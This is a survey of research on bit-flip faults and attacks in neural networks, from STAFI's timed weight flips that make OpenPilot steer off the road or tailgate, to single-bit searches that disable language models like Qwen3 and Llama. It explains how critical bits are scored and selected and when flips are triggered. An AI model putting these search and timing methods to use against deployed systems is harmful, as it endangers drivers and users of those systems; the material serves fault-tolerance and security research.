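*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports closed-loop tests on OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma.ai. OpenPilot steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Its neural network, Supercombo, predicts the car's path, the lane lines and the position of the vehicle ahead.

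The team's method, STAFI, flips two weight bits in each run and leaves them flipped. The team chose double flips because ECC can't repair two flips in the same block of memory, but the search doesn't require both bits to be in the same block.

There are billions of possible pairs, so STAFI narrows the search in four steps:

1. Score each weight w by (g × w)², where g is the gradient of the error in the predicted path, and keep the 100 weights with the highest scores.
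2. Choose a behaviour to provoke: acceleration, steering left, steering right, or acceleration combined with either.
3. Flip the candidate bits in those weights one at a time, run the network on recorded driving footage, and measure how far the predicted path moves in the chosen direction.
4. Keep the flip that moves the path furthest, then search again for the second bit.

This method is progressive bit search with a driving measure instead of the loss. Nearly all of the most damaging flips were in sign and exponent bits, so the team searched only the upper 16 bits of each FP32 weight.

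The second part of STAFI monitors the simulated car and uses simple rules to decide when to flip the chosen bits. It flips the acceleration bits when the car is closing on the vehicle ahead and would cover the gap in less than a set time, such as 2.5 seconds. It flips the steering bits when the car is moving fast enough and is near the lane line on the side the fault would steer it toward. STAFI flips the bits as soon as a rule is met, so the moment it picks is dangerous but not necessarily the worst one.

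### 473 hazards in 400 runs

Zhao and colleagues counted following another vehicle too closely and leaving the lane as hazards, and recorded collisions separately. Every run began with the car travelling at 35 mph (56 km/h), 50 metres behind another vehicle. The four scenarios were a curved road, a slowdown to 20 mph at an intersection, a full stop for an obstacle, and another vehicle cutting in. Each method had 400 runs of up to 60 simulated seconds, with 20 repeats for each combination of scenario and five fault types.

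For comparison, the team flipped two sign bits chosen from the whole network, from the 50 highest-scoring weights, or from the 20 highest-scoring weights. For each group, they tested flips both at a random time and at a time set by STAFI's rules. The table converts their percentages into counts.

| Bits flipped | Time of flip | Following too closely | Leaving the lane | Total hazards | Collisions |
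|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sign bits | random | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Sign bits, top 50 weights | random | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sign bits, top 20 weights | random | 12 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| Sign bits, top 20 weights | STAFI's rules | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| STAFI's bits | random | 124 | 272 | 396 | 322 |
| STAFI's bits | STAFI's rules | 169 | 304 | 473 | 342 |

Zhao and colleagues report that STAFI found 29.56 times as many hazard-causing faults as the best baseline, which matches 473 ÷ 16. The 473 is a count of hazards, not of distinct faults or bits, and a run counts twice if the car both follows too closely and leaves its lane. Each baseline had four lane departures, which matches the 1% rate in runs with no fault.

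Most of the gain came from the choice of bits. Flipped at random times, STAFI's bits caused about 25 times as many hazards as the best baseline, and the timing rules added another 19%. The rules also cut the average time to a hazard from 6.5 to 3.6 seconds. The comparison probably understates the effect of timing, because the team drew the random times from the part of the run where the car was moving fast and close to other traffic. However, for sign flips in the top 20 weights, the rules halved the number of hazards from close following. Those counts are too small to mean much.

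The baselines were weak because they could flip only sign bits, while STAFI could also flip exponent bits. *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, 2024) had used the same ranking of weights but flipped two bits of any kind within a weight. On OpenPilot, its top 50 weights produced hazards in 22.7% of runs. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the top 50 produced no more hazards than fault-free driving. The two studies used different scenarios, but much of the 29.56-fold gain may come from allowing exponent flips rather than from the search itself.

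The steering faults left little time to react. When STAFI chose bits to make the car steer right, the car left its lane in all 80 runs and collided in 70, and the first hazard came after 1.3 seconds on average. ISO 26262 calls the time available the fault tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) gives its definition as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. A safety mechanism has to detect the fault and respond within that interval. Because the interval is a minimum, it must be shorter for these faults than the 1.3-second average.

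STAFI was also effective on a newer OpenPilot version with a redesigned network and FP16 weights. Across 40 runs with acceleration faults, the car followed too closely in 14 and hit the vehicle ahead in 11.

### DriveFI: predicting the room left to stop

STAFI's timing rules build on an older idea, that a fault is dangerous when the car has little room to recover. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, expressed this room as a distance, the safety potential:

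δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is how far it travels before stopping under the hardest comfortable braking. The car is safe while δ is positive both ahead and to the side. A fault is critical if δ is positive before it and zero or negative after it.

In one of their examples, a car travelling at 33.5 metres per second (about 120 km/h) is accelerating when another vehicle moves into its lane, reducing δ from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, which pushes δ below zero, and braking can no longer prevent a crash. If the same fault had occurred a few seconds earlier, the car would have had 18 more metres of margin.

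Their tool, DriveFI, predicts δ with a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The variables include detected objects, planned commands and the car's speed, and the links follow the flow of data through the driving software over three time steps. The team trained this model on simulated drives with and without random faults. To assess a fault without simulating the rest of the drive, DriveFI sets one variable to its corrupted value, calculates the car's most likely speed and heading at the next step, and works out the new stopping distance from the equations of motion.

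The team tested DriveFI on three drives controlled by Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. Each drive had 2,400 camera frames and 41 types of fault that could occur in each frame, such as full throttle or a vanished obstacle. That makes 98,400 possible faults per drive, which would take 615 days to simulate. In under four hours, DriveFI picked out 561 faults as critical across the three drives. Simulating them took about 54 more hours, and 460 of them (82%) caused a hazard, meaning the car came within a metre of something ahead or crossed out of its lane. Nearly all of these hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian.

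By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards. If 460 of the 295,200 faults on DriveFI's list are hazardous, 5,000 random picks from that list should hit about eight. But the random injections drew from a different set of faults, which included 2,400 bit flips in a graphics processor running a different system, NVIDIA's DriveAV.

DriveFI's 561 faults are corrupted values in the software, such as a throttle command at its maximum, not safety-critical bits. A bit flip would first have to produce such a value. In the DriveAV experiments, which did flip bits, 1.9% of flips changed the commands sent to the car. Another 7.35% made the software crash or hang, which a backup system can detect and handle.

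Jha, Banerjee and colleagues give three reasons why the changed commands did no harm. The software soon replaces a bad command with a new one, its filters smooth out sudden changes, and many traffic situations leave room for error. In one run, the DriveAV software withstood 30 consecutive frames of corrupted throttle commands by braking to compensate, but in one Apollo run, 30 such frames left the car too little time to stop.

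### Objects that vanish and objects that aren't there

A corrupted number can affect a driving command through object detection. A detector draws boxes around the cars and people in an image, so a fault can make it miss a real object or report a false one. In *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), Qutub, Geissler and colleagues tested three detectors, YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, on street scenes and everyday photographs. They flipped 50,000 random bits in FP32 activations and 50,000 in FP32 weights, one at a time. They counted a flip as a failure if it changed the number of missed or false objects in an image without producing an infinite or NaN value.

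The failure rate was 0.4% to 1.8% for activation flips and 1.5% to 4.2% for weight flips, depending on the detector and the images. Nearly all the harmful weight flips hit the top exponent bit, which is one bit in 32, or 3.1%. The failure count includes a few flips that corrected one of the detector's mistakes.

The failures were often severe. In YOLOv3 on everyday photographs, a harmful activation flip added 333 false detections on average and removed 42% of the correct ones. In Faster R-CNN, harmful activation flips added almost no false detections but removed between a quarter and a third of the correct ones.

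The usual accuracy score for detectors doesn't show this difference. It pools objects from all images, so a few images full of false boxes can lower it sharply. Weight flips lowered YOLOv3's score on one set of street scenes from 89.4% to 34.4%, although they corrupted only 3.2% of the images. Faster R-CNN's score barely changed under activation flips, even though 0.7% of street images lost about a third of their correctly detected objects.

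Driving software tracks objects over time, so it can ignore a false object that appears in only one frame. Qutub and colleagues therefore also simulated permanent faults, in which a bit stays at 1, over a 126-frame video. They counted a false object as persistent if it occupied an area in at least 10 of 15 consecutive frames, or about half a second of video. Permanent faults in activations produced persistent false objects in 1.8% of cases, and permanent faults in weights did so in 3%. Almost all the persistent objects from weight faults were large, covering more than 15% of the image. The experiment did not involve a car, so it does not show how often the software would have braked or swerved.

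### How many changed outputs become hazards

Few experiments count both changed outputs and hazards. In the DriveAV tests, about 46 of the 2,400 bit flips changed a command, and none caused a hazard. With so few changed commands, the true share of them that would cause a hazard could still be as high as 6%.

The share was much higher when the fault was in the input data. In *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh (2018) corrupted the data that OpenPilot receives. Of the faults that took effect, 99.4% changed the system's behaviour and 35.8% led to a hazard. Corrupting the camera's estimate of the distance to the car ahead caused no hazards, because OpenPilot relied mainly on radar for that.

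In *Exploiting Temporal Data Diversity for Detecting Safety-critical Faults in AV Compute Systems*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2022) chose risky scenarios, such as a vehicle cutting in or a crash just ahead. In each run, they corrupted the result of one random graphics-processor instruction. Six of 1,500 runs ended in a collision or took the car more than two metres off its normal path.

| Study | Fault | Hazards, as a share of all faults | Hazards, as a share of faults that changed the output |
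|---|---|---|---|
| Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, DriveAV | random bit flip in the processor | 0% | 0 of about 46 |
| Jha, Cui and colleagues, research driving software | random error in one instruction | 0.4% | not reported |
| Schmedding and colleagues, OpenPilot | two random bits in one weight | 2.6% | not reported |
| Schmedding and colleagues, research driving software | two random bits in one weight | 5.9% | not reported |
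| Rubaiyat and colleagues, OpenPilot | corrupted input data | 35.8% of those that took effect | 36% |

Estimates of the share of changed commands that become hazards therefore range from none to about a third. For random bit flips in the processor, most changed commands appear not to become hazards. This matters for the 10 FIT limit, which covers only failures that violate a safety goal. The result does not carry over to flips in the weights, because those last from frame to frame. In tests by Jha, Cui and colleagues, permanent processor faults were likewise worse than brief ones, causing collisions or large deviations in 2% of runs.

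A hazard does not always become an accident. In Schmedding and colleagues' OpenPilot tests, random weight flips caused hazards in 2.6% of runs but collisions in only 0.1%. OpenPilot detected a problem and handed control back to the driver in 21.4% of runs. The research system had no such checks, and all of its hazards led to accidents.

Repeated use can also turn a small error into a large failure. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut the success rate on a simulated robot task from 88% to zero by flipping three chosen bits in the model's weights. Flipping 300 random bits left it at 80%.

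When failure is defined as a driving hazard, a bit is critical only at particular times and in particular situations. In DriveFI's three drives, only 68 of the 7,200 frames contained a critical fault. One drive had none, because no other vehicle shared the car's lane. In another, losing the lane markings was dangerous in bends with no vehicle ahead, but elsewhere the car could follow the traffic.

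The part of the software that matters most also depends on the driving situation. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) compared bit flips in the perception, planning and control software of a driving system running on real embedded hardware. Control faults did the most harm overall and perception faults the least. Control faults were especially harmful on sharp bends, while overtaking was more sensitive to planning faults.

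A critical fraction based on hazards would therefore have to be an average over moments and situations, weighted by how often drivers meet them. For the same network and bits, a test made up of near-collisions would overstate the fraction, and a test on an empty road could give a value of zero.

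## Single weight bits that disable a language model

Researchers have rarely tested damaged language models against a safety condition comparable to the hazards used in driving tests. Most measure how well a model answers exam questions or predicts text, so the bits they find are critical but not necessarily safety-critical. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* reports that flipping a single bit can also alter a model's safety behaviour.

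In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan looked for single weight bits that ruin a language model when flipped. They found such bits in all seven models in their main experiment. The largest, Qwen3-14B, has 14.8 billion weights, or about 240 billion bits in BF16. That is far too many to flip one at a time, so they scored the weights and tested only the 100 best candidates.

### How the search narrows billions of weights to 100

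The score estimates how much harm one flip in a weight could do:

score = |gradient of the loss| × largest allowed change to the weight.

Progressive bit search also uses the gradient. A bit flip is allowed only if the resulting weight stays between the smallest and largest weights in its layer. This limit rules out jumps to 10³⁸, which are easy to detect and can crash the program.

Some large changes remain possible. Suppose the weights in a layer run from −1 to 1. Flipping the sign of a weight of 0.5 changes it by 1, the most that one bit flip can change it within that range. Flipping the sign of a weight of 0.001 changes it by 0.002. But in BF16, one of that weight's lower exponent bits is 0, and flipping it multiplies the weight by 256. The result, 0.256, is still within the range, and the change is more than 100 times as large as from the sign flip.

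The same limit makes the search fast. If R is the difference between the largest and smallest weights in a layer, no allowed flip can change a weight by more than R, so a weight with gradient g cannot score above |g| × R. The search keeps a list of the 100 highest scores so far and works through each layer from the largest gradient to the smallest. When |g| × R drops below the lowest score on the list, no remaining weight in that layer can make the list, so the search skips the rest. With R = 2 and a lowest score of 0.5, for example, it can stop at the first gradient below 0.25.

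In Qwen3-14B, this reduced the number of scores to calculate from 14.8 billion to 15,569. The shortcut cannot lose a candidate, because every skipped weight would have scored too low. The gradient is only a rough guide to the effect of a flip, so the team then flipped each of the 100 candidates in turn and measured the damaged model's accuracy on 100 questions. The whole search took about 18 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor.

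### One flip is enough, but less often in INT8

Guo and colleagues counted a bit as critical if flipping it pushed accuracy below random guessing. Guessing gives 25% accuracy on MMLU, which offers four answers per question, and 50% on SST-2, where the model labels film reviews as positive or negative.

An INT8 model keeps some numbers, such as biases and normalisation weights, in floating point. The team searched each quantised model twice, once with only the INT8 weights and once with the floating-point numbers included. The table shows how many critical bits they found among the candidates, first for MMLU and then for SST-2.

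| Model | BF16 model | INT8 model, INT8 weights only | INT8 model, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 / 62 | 2 / 31 | 62 / 31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 / 15 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 / 8 | 2 / 1 | 8 / 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 / 30 | 2 / 1 | 4 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 52 / 59 | 2 / 9 | 4 / 13 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 22 / 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 / 37 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 6 |

In all 14 BF16 tests, the worst single bit flip reduced accuracy to zero. Guessing would still get a quarter or half of the answers right, so the damaged models had probably stopped giving valid answers.

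INT8 weights were harder to exploit. One flip was enough in 11 of the 14 tests. In the other three, Qwen3-4B needed three flips on the film reviews, and Gemma 3 12B needed five on MMLU and seven on the reviews. When the search also included the small part of the model that quantisation leaves in floating point, one flip was enough every time. For Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU, the number of critical bits found rose from 2 to 62, so nearly all of them are probably in that part.

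The flips also damaged the models on tasks the search had not used. Flipping bits chosen with MMLU questions reduced the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to zero on film reviews and school mathematics problems. On ARC-Easy, the multiple-choice science test, accuracy fell from 79% to 32% for Llama and from 83% to 41% for Qwen, which is still above guessing.

Earlier methods needed several flips. The evolutionary search of Das and colleagues starts with a large set of flips that ruins the model, creates many variations of it, and keeps the small sets that still ruin the model. In an INT8 version of Llama 3 8B Instruct, it cut a set of 5,872 flips to three, which together lowered MMLU accuracy from 67.3% to zero. In a direct comparison, Guo and colleagues did the same with one flip. The smallest damaging set for this model therefore has size k = 1, and the earlier result of three was only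 an upper limit.

In the same comparison, progressive bit search also took three flips. The two methods rank bits in INT8 weights almost the same way, because flipping the top bit always causes the largest change. The difference probably comes from testing, since progressive bit search tries one bit per layer in each round and is guided by the loss, whereas Guo and colleagues tried 100 bits and measured accuracy.

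What a search finds also depends on which bits it may flip. Almalky and colleagues flipped 500 sign bits in an FP32 version of Qwen-1.8B, and its accuracy on film reviews stayed at 94%. In the same model, Guo and colleagues found that 74 of their 100 candidate bits were critical according to their table, or 71 according to their text.

### Why 40 critical bits is a lower limit

On MMLU, 40 of the 100 candidates in the BF16 version of Qwen3-14B were critical. This 40% measures how well the score picks out harmful flips, not the model's critical fraction. Dividing 40 by all 240 billion bits gives a lower bound on the critical fraction of about one in six billion, but the true value could be much larger.

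The list always stops at 100 candidates. When half or more of them are critical, as in Qwen3-1.7B, a longer list would almost certainly contain more critical bits. The list also includes only one bit per weight, the one whose allowed flip changes the weight most, although a weight can have several critical bits.

The range limit excludes flips of the top exponent bit, which caused nearly all the damage in floating-point image classifiers. *TFL* (2026), a later attack that uses the same score and limit, notes that such flips can severely degrade a language model too. In most of the classifiers that Hong and colleagues tested, this bit was critical in almost half of the weights. If the same were true of Qwen3-14B, it would have about seven billion critical bits instead of 40. Image classifiers are too different from language models for this to be an estimate, but it shows how many critical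 bits the range limit could exclude.

The failure test is also strict. With 100 four-choice questions, a model that guesses at random scores below 25 only about 45% of the time, so a flip that reduced the model to guessing would go uncounted more often than not.

All this makes the counts a poor basis for comparing models. Qwen3-4B had 15 critical bits on MMLU, Qwen3-14B had 40 and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B had 53, so there is no clear trend with size. The number can also change a lot between experiments. The paper's main results give four critical bits on MMLU for the INT8 version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with all weights included, but the comparison with earlier attacks gives 39 under the same conditions. The model in that comparison may be a different one, since the text calls it Llama 3.1 and the table calls it Llama 3.

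### Why random sampling cannot settle the number

Most random bit flips in a language model have no noticeable effect. No realistic number of random flips could establish that this is true of every bit, although *Invisible Hands* (2025), which presents another attack, treats it as confirmed.

As with the 100 random flips in ResNet-18, if n random flips are all harmless, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 3/n of the bits are critical. The table applies this to the 2.4 × 10¹¹ bits of Qwen3-14B. Its times assume that each flip takes about eight seconds to test, as it did when Guo and colleagues tested their candidates on this model.

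| Random flips, all harmless | Critical bits that could still exist | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 7 billion | 13 minutes |
| 10,000 | about 70 million | 22 hours |
| 1 million | about 700,000 | 3 months |
| 17.8 billion | about 40 | 4,400 years |

If the 40 known bits are the only critical ones, a million random flips would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of hitting any of them. All million flips would therefore almost certainly be harmless if the model has 40 critical bits, but they could also be harmless if it has 700,000.

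The difference has little effect on the risk from random faults, because at most three in a million flips do harm in either case. But it is very important to an engineer who wants a complete list of the critical bits.

### Where the known bits cluster

A language model passes its text through a stack of layers, which programmers usually number from zero. Each layer contains a feed-forward part that expands the numbers it receives, processes them and compresses them again using a matrix called the down-projection. The layer adds the result to a running set of activations that all later layers use, so an error in the result can affect the rest of the model.

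Guo and colleagues found many of the critical bits of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in the down-projection of layer 1. In Gemma 3 12B, the critical bits clustered in layers 11 to 17.

To see whether the Llama model was vulnerable only in the down-projection of layer 1, the team excluded it and repeated the search. They still found 18 bits that each reduced accuracy to near zero when flipped alone, most of them in the down-projection of layer 0.

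The clusters partly reflect how the search works. A weight's gradient is its input activation times the gradient of the sum it feeds into, so a weight with a very large input tends to get a high score. The search tests only high-scoring weights, so it could easily miss critical bits where activations are small.

### Super weights and outlier activations

A few weights in some language models matter far more than the others, which may explain why single flips can be so damaging. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy over seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Zeroing the 7,000 other weights of largest magnitude, some of them larger than that one weight, lowered accuracy only to 69%.

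They called such weights super weights. Most of the models they examined had no more than three, and none had more than six. All the super weights were in down-projections, usually in an early layer.

A super weight multiplies an already large activation to produce an enormous one, which later layers carry forward almost unchanged, whatever the prompt. Zeroing the super weight of Llama-7B shrank this activation by 75%. Restoring the activation while leaving the weight at zero recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

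Without its super weight, the model gives common words and punctuation too much probability. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9%.

Flipping one bit of a weight can come close to zeroing it. In BF16, a weight of 0.8 has a stored exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary, and changing any of the first four 1s to 0 divides the weight by at least 256. A super weight of about this size should therefore contain at least four critical bits, but the search by Guo and colleagues would list at most one of them. In INT8, the largest weight that uses a given scale is stored as 127 or −127, and flipping its top bit turns it into −1 or 1.

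A flip in an ordinary weight can also do harm if the weight multiplies an outlier activation. *Rotated Robustness* traced several collapses of OPT-125M to single bits. All the affected weights multiplied the same activation, which reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. A flip in one of these weights therefore changes the next sum about 30 times as much as the same flip in a neighbouring weight.

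In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the zeroing test on ten models. Zeroing super weights at published positions in five of the models raised perplexity by a factor of several hundred or more in each. In the other five, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, zeroing the two largest weights had almost no effect.

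The second result shows that size alone does not identify a critical weight. In one of the unaffected models, the largest weights were about 1.2, compared with 0.83 in a model that collapsed. The five models may still have super weights, because Subramanian and colleagues did not check them for spikes in the activations, which is how Yu and colleagues find super weights.

Their results also show that whether a model counts as disabled depends on the test. Zeroing two super weights in OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.6 to about 42,000, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell only from 73% to 61%. On ARC-Easy, the model's answer is whichever of a few fixed options it gives the highest probability, and a model that can no longer write coherent text can still rank those options sensibly. This may also be why Guo and colleagues saw a smaller fall on ARC-Easy than on other tasks.

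### Do the locations match?

All the super weights that Yu and colleagues found were in down-projections, and many of the critical bits in Llama 3.1 8B are too. The evidence on whether they occur in the same layers is mixed.

In older models, super weights and enormous activations appear in about the same layers. Yu and colleagues found the super weight in layer 1 of Llama 2 7B and layer 3 of Llama 2 13B. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the enormous activations first appear in layer 2 of the 7B model and layer 4 of the 13B model. The one-layer difference may exist only because one team counted layers from zero and the other from one.

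In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the critical bits cluster in layers 1 and 0, but Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the enormous activations emerge in layer 7. Yu and colleagues do not list super weights for this model or for Gemma 3, so the two cannot be compared directly. The cluster in layers 11 to 17 of Gemma 3 12B is also deeper than most known super weights. Outliers therefore plausibly explain some critical bits, but the evidence does not show that they explain most of them.

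### Testing 64 bits from each of five methods

Guo and colleagues tested bits they chose using their own score. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) compared five other ways of choosing bits in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*. For each of three language models with INT8 weights, they took 64 bits from each method, flipped each bit on its own, and measured accuracy on 1,140 MMLU questions.

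Two of the methods, from Galil and colleagues, pick large weights in early layers, either directly or after one extra pass through the network. Another, from *Invisible Hands*, looks for the most fragile layer, then chooses weights within it. The others are progressive bit search and Das and colleagues' AttentionBreaker. The table shows how many of the 64 bits reduced the model's accuracy by at least a tenth.

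| Method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large early weights | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large early weights, one extra pass | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| Most fragile layer first | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| AttentionBreaker | 64 | 0 | 63 |
| Progressive bit search | 4 | 5 | 45 |

A method that finds almost only critical bits in one model can find none in another. In Mistral-7B, 62 of the 64 bits that AttentionBreaker selected each removed at least half of the model's accuracy when flipped. In Gemma-2-2B, none of the bits it selected removed as much as a tenth. Only 5 of the 320 selections that the five methods made in Gemma-2-2B removed a tenth or more, and all 5 came from progressive bit search.

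In Llama-2-7B, flipping any one of 61 of AttentionBreaker's 64 bits raised perplexity from about 8 to more than 1,000. Accuracy is a less clear measure of the damage. Only one of the 64 flips halved it, which makes the model seem more resistant than Mistral-7B, but the intact Llama model scores just 47.1%, so falling all the way to guessing removes only 47% of its accuracy.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-2B held up better because its activation outliers differ from those of the other models, but they did not test this. Similarly, Gemma 3 12B was the only model in Guo and colleagues' study with no critical bits among the INT8 candidates on either task. However, it had 22 in BF16 on MMLU, so the resistance may not extend to floating point.

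Wang and colleagues may have increased the damage by quantising each weight matrix with a single scale, because one outlier then enlarges the effect of a flip in any weight of the matrix. *Rotated Robustness* used a separate scale for each output of a matrix, so an outlier affects only the weights that share its scale.

### Transfer to vision-language models

Developers often build a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, by adding an image-processing network to an existing language model and training it further. Wang and colleagues tested nine such models, three built on each of their language models. They flipped the bits at the positions they had already chosen instead of searching for new ones.

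Most of the damaging positions were still damaging in models built on the original ones. In the models built on Mistral-7B, 62 or 63 of AttentionBreaker's 64 bits removed at least half of the accuracy on image questions. In those built on Llama-2-7B, all 64 did. That is more than in Llama-2-7B itself, partly because the image questions have no fixed list of answers, so a broken model cannot score 25% by guessing. In the Gemma-based models, only progressive bit search found bits that did this much harm, and five or six of its 64 did.

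Further training changes the values of the weights, but apparently not which positions matter most. Yu and colleagues also found that super weights stayed in the same positions after developers trained a model to follow instructions. Hong and colleagues had earlier found the same in retrained image classifiers.

Some bit flips changed a model's answers without lowering its accuracy much. On Llama-2-7B, 18 of the 64 bits found by progressive bit search each made the model, when flipped, give one answer to more than half of the MMLU questions. For 16 of them, that answer was usually "A". At least 14 of the 18 lowered accuracy by less than a tenth, so they would look harmless in a test that measured only accuracy.

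## Random bit flips while a language model runs or trains

An attacker can search for the few bits that disable a language model, but a particle strike or a failing circuit flips bits regardless of their importance. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li measured how much such accidental flips hurt Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B, three language models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights each. They tested the models on 13 tasks. In nine, the model chooses from fixed answers, and in the other four it writes out the solution to a mathematics or programming problem.

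In each trial, their tool, LLMFI, flips one random bit in an FP16 number while the model answers one question. Flipping an activation imitates a fault in the arithmetic circuits, while flipping a weight imitates a memory fault, and the wrong weight stays in use for the rest of the answer. The team also varied when the fault occurred. A language model first reads the whole prompt and saves some of its activations for later, then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

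The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost because of the flips. Each figure is an average over the three models, calculated from the team's results for each task. Without faults, the models averaged 67.3% on the fixed-answer tasks and 40.9% on the written ones.

| When the fault begins | Fixed answers, activation flip | Fixed answers, weight flip | Written answers, activation flip | Written answers, weight flip |
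|---|---|---|---|---|
| While reading the prompt | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| At the first output token | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| At a later token | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Faults at the first token caused the largest losses on any one task, which were 4.2 points on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages) and 5.0 points on HumanEval (programming problems).

### Why timing matters

On a fixed-answer task, the first token the model generates is usually the answer, so an activation error during that step can change the answer directly, while a later fault usually has no effect on it. A weight flip during that step does little because the model has only one token to process before it answers. A weight flipped before the model processes the prompt can distort the saved activations for the whole prompt.

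Written answers are more exposed to weight flips, which affect every token that follows. On all four written tasks, a weight flip at the first token did slightly more damage than one present from the start of the prompt, and the reason is unclear.

The figures for later tokens probably understate the danger. The team placed each fault at a random position within the maximum answer length, 512 tokens for HumanEval, so some faults came after the model had finished answering. When they injected faults at fixed steps instead, the model recovered less often from early faults than from late ones. For one mathematics problem, they injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most steps but fell by up to 10% at two of them. The team suggest that these two steps produce tokens that the rest of the reasoning depends on, such as a number used in a calculation.

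Flips in the saved activations lowered accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, by only 0.2 to 0.8 points. However, the effect varied greatly by layer. In Phi, flips in layer 8's saved activations left accuracy at 82.5%, while flips in layer 9's reduced it to 73.3%.

### One exponent bit does most of the damage

Flipping the top exponent bit in Phi's activations while the model processed the prompt lowered its BoolQ score by 21.2 points. A random flip in an FP16 number hits that bit one time in 16, so this position alone should lower the average score by 21.2 ÷ 16 ≈ 1.3 points. The measured drop from flips in random positions was also 1.3 points, so flips in the other positions must have done little harm on average, although flips in the worst of those positions lowered the score by 3.5 points.

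The team also flipped two bits in the same weight. Phi's average over the 13 tasks was 65.5% without faults, 64.0% with one flip and 61.9% with two. Two flips lowered the average slightly more than twice as much as one. This fits the same explanation, because two flips are twice as likely to include the top exponent bit.

Huang, Di and Li rank quantised integers as the format that recovers best from a flip, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. They put BF16 below FP16 because BF16 has a wider exponent. FP32's exponent is as wide as BF16's, but FP32 probably does better because it has twice as many bits, so a random flip is half as likely to hit the top exponent bit.

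### Where errors grow and where they fade

To compare depths, the team flipped activation bits in one block at a time, always at the first token. Flips in any of the first 29 of Phi's 32 blocks lowered its ARC score by 3.0 to 3.9 points, and flips in any of the last three lowered it by 4.8 to 5.0. Later blocks can shrink an error that starts early, but only modestly, since flips in the first 29 blocks still did about 60% to 80% as much harm as flips in the last three.

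Within the last block, flips did the most harm in the output of the down-projection, where they lowered BoolQ scores by 7.2 points in Phi, 10.0 in DeepSeek and 10.4 in Gemma. They did the least harm in the output of the matrix that expands the activations, which in Phi turns 3,072 numbers into 16,384. The team suggests that expansion spreads an error over many numbers, while compression in the down-projection concentrates it.

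The position of the matrices could also explain the difference. An error in the output of the down-projection reaches the later layers directly, whereas an error in the expanded numbers must first pass through the down-projection. Each block has only one compressing matrix of this kind, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

A mixture-of-experts version of Phi, with 42 billion weights, withstood weight flips better than the small version. Flips present while the model read the prompt lowered its ARC score by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 for the small model, and its BoolQ score by 1.5 points, compared with 2.3. Only 20% to 30% of the experts took part in answering, and flips in the others had no effect. The large model had no consistent advantage against activation flips. A single error in the router, which chooses the experts, can severely degrade the model, but the router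 holds less than 0.1% of the weights, so a random flip rarely hits it.

### Faults inside GPU instructions

LLMFI changes only the model's own numbers, but a graphics processor also handles data that keeps the program running, such as memory addresses and counters. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues flipped bits in the input registers of individual instructions while six small language models ran on an NVIDIA A100. They counted any change in the output tokens as silent data corruption, a stricter test than counting only wrong final answers.

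A single flip caused a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. If the eight flips acted independently, we would expect 1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ ≈ 85.9%, so there is little sign that they cancelled or reinforced one another.

Most of these failures were crashes, which is the biggest difference from software injection. A corrupted address often points outside the memory the program may use, which crashes it. Sometimes the wrong address is still valid, and the program silently reads or writes the wrong data. Such address errors caused 11% of the 200 silent corruptions the team traced, and wrong numerical values caused the other 89%.

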